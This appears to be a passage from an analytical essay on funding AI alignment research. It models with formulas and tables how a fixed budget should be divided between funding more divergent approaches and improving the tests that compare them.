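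People who can judge unusual proposals may be the scarcest of all. One participant in the May exchange estimated that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and thought they tended to have strong opinions and favoured directions. The participant would have liked the same 10 to 20 people to do everything. This participant had been around a lot of grantmaking but had not taken part in decisions on projects outside the dominant methods. Another participant said that leading interpretability researchers could advise on far more proposals than funders asked them about. If that is true in other areas, part of the shortage comes from funders not asking the people who could advise them.

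A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of expert judges would matter most when funders are choosing a shortlist. If two judges each spent three hours on every one of the Alignment Project's 800 applications, the reviews would take 4,800 hours. Twenty people could do that in six weeks of full-time work, which few leading researchers would agree to. Reading only the 101 shortlisted proposals would take each of them about 30 hours. Funders can therefore get experts to judge a shortlist fairly easily, but other people will usually choose it.

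Funders could instead let more people approve grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn started, gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each to approve small grants quickly. As with a golden ticket, a researcher then needs to convince only one of them rather than a committee. This makes it more likely that someone will understand an unfamiliar idea, but also that someone will fund a bad one.

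Training more judges is harder. MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, has tried to develop their research taste, meaning their sense of which projects are worth doing. The results were mixed, which one participant in the exchange attributed to a lack of good feedback on whether anyone's taste had improved. More money for training would not fix that unless funders also checked judges' predictions against outcomes.

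## Dividing a fixed budget between new approaches and better tests

A funder with a fixed budget can use the selection model to calculate how much wider the spread of approaches would have to be to match the benefit of a given amount of extra testing. The better purchase is then whichever of the two costs less.

### The exchange rate between testing and spread

The variance of the measurement error, τ², is the sum of v, the part from validity error, and s, the part from sampling error. The selection gain is then

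G = e(n) × σ² / √(σ² + v + s)

Doubling the testing budget halves s and leaves v unchanged. To find an equally valuable increase in spread, keep the old tests and look for a new spread, σ′, that gives the same gain:

σ′⁴ / (σ′² + v + s) = σ⁴ / (σ² + v + s/2)

When σ, v and s are all 1, the right-hand side is 1/2.5, or 0.4, so

σ′⁴ − 0.4σ′² − 0.8 = 0

This quadratic equation in σ′² has the positive solution 1.117, so the new spread is 1.057. Doubling the testing budget therefore has the same benefit as increasing the spread by 5.7%. The table gives the same calculation for other tests, with ten approaches and a spread of 1.

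| Validity variance (v) | Sampling variance (s) | G now | G with twice the testing budget | Equally valuable increase in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 17% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.4% |

The tests in the last two rows are equally inaccurate, but extra testing is worth about 12 times as much spread when all the error comes from sampling. In the last row, a new test that halved v would raise G to 0.63, the same gain as from a 14% increase in spread.

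For small changes there is a simpler rule. A 1% increase in spread is worth the same as increasing the testing budget by

2(σ² + 2v + 2s) / s per cent

This is 10% when v and s are both 1, 4.2% when v is 0 and s is 9, and 38% when v is 8 and s is 1. It never falls below 4%, however noisy the tests are. Doubling the testing budget never helps more than a 19% increase in spread would.

Whether to buy more testing depends on how much it would cost to get the same benefit from more spread. Suppose a funder spends $1 million on testing, and v and s are both 1. Doubling the testing budget is the better purchase only if 5.7% more spread would cost over $1 million.

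Funders choose individual projects rather than percentages of spread, so it helps to consider the effect of a single unusual project. Suppose a funder replaces one of the ten approaches with a project that has the same average value but a wider range of possible values, and developers discount every score for its likely error. For the swap to be worth as much as doubling the testing budget, the new project's standard deviation has to be about 1.4 when v and s are both 1, and about 1.8 when v is 0 and s is 9. The funder can then compare the cost of doubling the tests with the extra cost of the unusual project.

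### The price of divergence

Unusual projects may also be worse on average. When v and s are both 1, raising the spread of all ten approaches from 1 to 1.5 increases G from 0.89 to 1.68. The funder therefore still gains by choosing the wider set if its average is less than 0.79 lower.

This allowance changes little as tests improve. It is 0.77 with perfect tests and falls to 0.55 when the error variance is 9. It shrinks faster if unusual approaches are harder to test. If v rises from 1 to 3 along with the spread, it falls from 0.79 to 0.50.

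A 50% increase in spread is also a lot to expect. The citation data on highly novel papers implied an increase of at most 9%, and citation results varied 23% more in the Austrian 1000 Ideas programme than in the fund's standard grants. If these figures carried over to alignment, and v and s were both 1, the allowable drop would be 0.14 for the 9% increase and 0.35 for the 23% increase. Even the 9% increase would then help more than doubling the testing budget, provided the average stayed the same.

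A single divergent project can be worth funding even if its average value is much lower, because developers can ignore it if it fails. In the swap described above, a project with an average value one point lower would need a standard deviation of about 2.0, instead of 1.4, to be worth as much as doubling the tests.

### Buying the right kind of repetition

A larger testing budget reduces sampling error only if researchers repeat the part of the test that causes the error. They usually test one team's implementation of an alignment method, and another team might implement the same idea better or worse.

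In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write several programs for each of a set of machine-learning ideas. The programs classified data in tables, a task unrelated to alignment. Accuracy typically varied between programs for the same idea with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. When each program was run with three random seeds, between 69% and 83% of programs scored the same every time.

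They calculated that running each program with a second seed would be worthwhile only if writing a new program took about 10 to 13 times as long as a run. In their experiments, it took only about three to four times as long, so writing new programs was the better use of time. Alignment methods can take people months to implement, which makes repeated runs more attractive. But a funder who tests only one team's implementation of an idea will learn more about that team's code than about the idea.

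The highest-scoring programs did about 0.4 points better than fresh implementations of the same ideas, although a few tasks accounted for much of this gap. Averaging five implementations before choosing an idea did not clearly lead to better choices than using one.

Repeating test questions also adds little precision, as in Miller's example. Based on the figures in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), running each problem in a coding test an unlimited number of times would narrow the confidence interval by only about 12%. Repetition is therefore worthwhile mainly when new problems are expensive.

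### Published models of similar choices

The closest published models come from companies that run A/B tests, which are randomised trials of changes to a product. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) used Netflix data to study how many ideas a company should test with a fixed number of users to divide among the tests. They assume that the ideas vary in value around an average of zero or slightly less, and that the company adopts every idea whose expected value is positive after the test.

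For one programme with 250 million users, they found that if testing had no other costs, Netflix should test several orders of magnitude more ideas, each on far fewer people. Returns from adding users diminished rapidly, while adding ideas stayed valuable for much longer. Including a fixed cost per test lowered the best number of ideas to test, but it was still several times the number Netflix was testing. They also suggest seeking more diverse ideas when it is hard to raise their average quality.

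If the company can adopt only one idea, the best number of tests is much smaller, because with many small tests the winner is more likely to owe its score to luck. The selection model gives a similar answer. Suppose a fixed number of test items is shared equally among approaches, and v and s are both 1 with ten approaches. The best number of approaches is then about 19, ignoring development costs. If v is instead 0 and s is 9 with ten approaches, the best number is six.

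Alignment lies between these cases, since developers can combine some methods but have to choose between others. Measurement is also easier for Netflix because it can observe how real users respond, so most of its error is sampling error, whereas alignment researchers have to use proxies.

The best split also depends on how the value of ideas is distributed. According to *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), a company should run a few large tests if most of its gains come from typical ideas, and many smaller ones if they come from rare, very large successes. Sudijono and colleagues found that many small tests can also be best when values follow a normal distribution, so a funder cannot decide based only on how likely very large successes are.

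Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derived a formula for the value of testing a single idea. It also applies to an alignment approach that developers would adopt only if it seemed better than their current method. Let μ be the approach's average value relative to that method, and let p = σ²/√(σ² + v + s). With φ and Φ as before, the value of the test is

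pφ(μ/p) + μΦ(μ/p)

The table applies the formula to an approach that is on average one point worse than the current method.

| Spread of the approach's possible values | Error variance of 9 | Error variance of 1 | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

A noisy test of the more uncertain of two approaches is worth more than a perfect test of the other. But better testing also adds more when an approach is uncertain, so a funder who backs more uncertain approaches has more reason to pay for good tests.

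Drug research suggests that improving a poor test can be worth more than running more candidates through it. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) modelled the search for rare successful drugs among very many candidates and found that raising the correlation between a test and patients' outcomes by 0.1 could matter more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. They suggest that a decline in the tests' validity helps explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 even as screening became far cheaper.

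The effect is smaller when there are few alignment approaches. With ten, raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.5 helps as much as increasing the number of approaches to about 23.

Better information may also lead a funder to spend more. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) studies how an operator should assign AI models to jobs under a budget. In one comparison, better information about the models' quality raised the average quality of the work from 0.48 to 0.53. Spending also rose, from $3,109 to $4,386 per million requests, because the operator used more of the budget on better models. A reliable alignment test could similarly justify a large investment in an approach that now gets a small grant.

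*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a company should divide its computing power among safety research, making AI more capable and serving customers. In one scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Both figures follow from assumptions about risk. The model also treats safety research as a single stock of knowledge, so it does not directly compare new approaches with better tests. But it does imply that knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining danger, which is a reason to fund whichever option produces knowledge sooner. That will often be a larger version of an existing test.

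### When each purchase is the better one

More testing is likely to be the smaller lever under these conditions:

- **Scores are already accurate.** When v is 0 and s is 0.1, even perfect tests would raise the gain by only 5%.
- **The remaining error is validity error.** Only a different test would then help much.
- **The candidates are close in value or share one assumption.** If half the variance in true value comes from a shared assumption, doubling the testing budget raises G by 0.06 instead of 0.08 when v and s are both 1. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an overview from 2023, described the big AI companies as "betting the farm" on scalable oversight, which it said would work only if capabilities did not jump suddenly. Testing versions of scalable oversight against each other would not protect developers from such a jump.
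- **First trials are cheap.** A funder can then try several divergent approaches and continue only the promising ones, provided the early results are informative.

The opposite conditions favour testing:

- **Scores are mostly noise that money can remove.** Doubling the testing budget then raises the gain by up to 41%.
- **Many untested ideas already exist.** Suppose developers have ten approaches but have tested only five, and v and s are both 1. Testing the other five raises G by 0.22. Spending the same money on doubling the tests of the first five raises it by only 0.06.
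- **A false pass is dangerous.** The selection gain leaves out the harm from relying on a method that does not work. If that harm is large, as Worley expects for advanced AI, a stricter test can be worth buying even when it hardly improves the ranking.
- **Successes would go unrecognised.** A divergent project is a poor purchase if the chance of recognising its success is below the threshold calculated earlier, which was 27% in the example.

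A field can meet conditions from both lists. For example, if approaches share an assumption and a false pass is dangerous, the funder may need both an approach that doesn't rely on that assumption and a test that shows when the assumption fails.

### What researchers have estimated for alignment

Sampling error is the easiest quantity to estimate, because researchers can calculate it from the test items and repeated training runs. They know much less about validity error. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the variation between scorers was nearly ten times the sampling error of a test with 1,000 items. Taken at face value, this would make v more than 90 times as large as s. That is probably an overestimate when the goal is to rank methods, because errors common to all of them don't change their order.

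Most papers would not help a funder improve on this guess. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* observes that machine-learning researchers routinely report confidence intervals but rarely test whether their findings hold in new settings. It recommends following climate scientists, who compare models built on different assumptions. Alignment researchers could likewise compare tests built on different assumptions, and estimate v from the tests' disagreements about which method is best.

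Expert opinion is almost the only evidence on how widely true values vary. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine grants. Many attributed most of the total value to a single grant and thought several others nearly worthless. One gave 71% of the value to a grant for research on the global politics of AI.

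These answers suggest that the grants varied widely in value, with a few worth far more than the rest, but they are weak evidence about alignment methods. The grants also varied greatly in size and included policy work. When the same researcher estimated a grant's value in two ways, the 90% intervals often did not overlap. The researchers' estimates mostly agreed after an hour's discussion, which could reflect shared knowledge or social pressure.

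Nobody has estimated how much better or worse unusual alignment approaches are on average than conventional ones, or how much it costs to widen the spread of approaches by a given amount. The average cost of an Alignment Project grant does not show how much the projects differed from one another or from earlier work.

The cost of better measurement is also uncertain. Researchers can work out the cost of rerunning an existing test, but not the cost of inventing a valid new one. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) concludes that researchers still need to study how to compare the information different evaluations provide with the burden they impose, and that no single metric can measure how informative an evaluation is.
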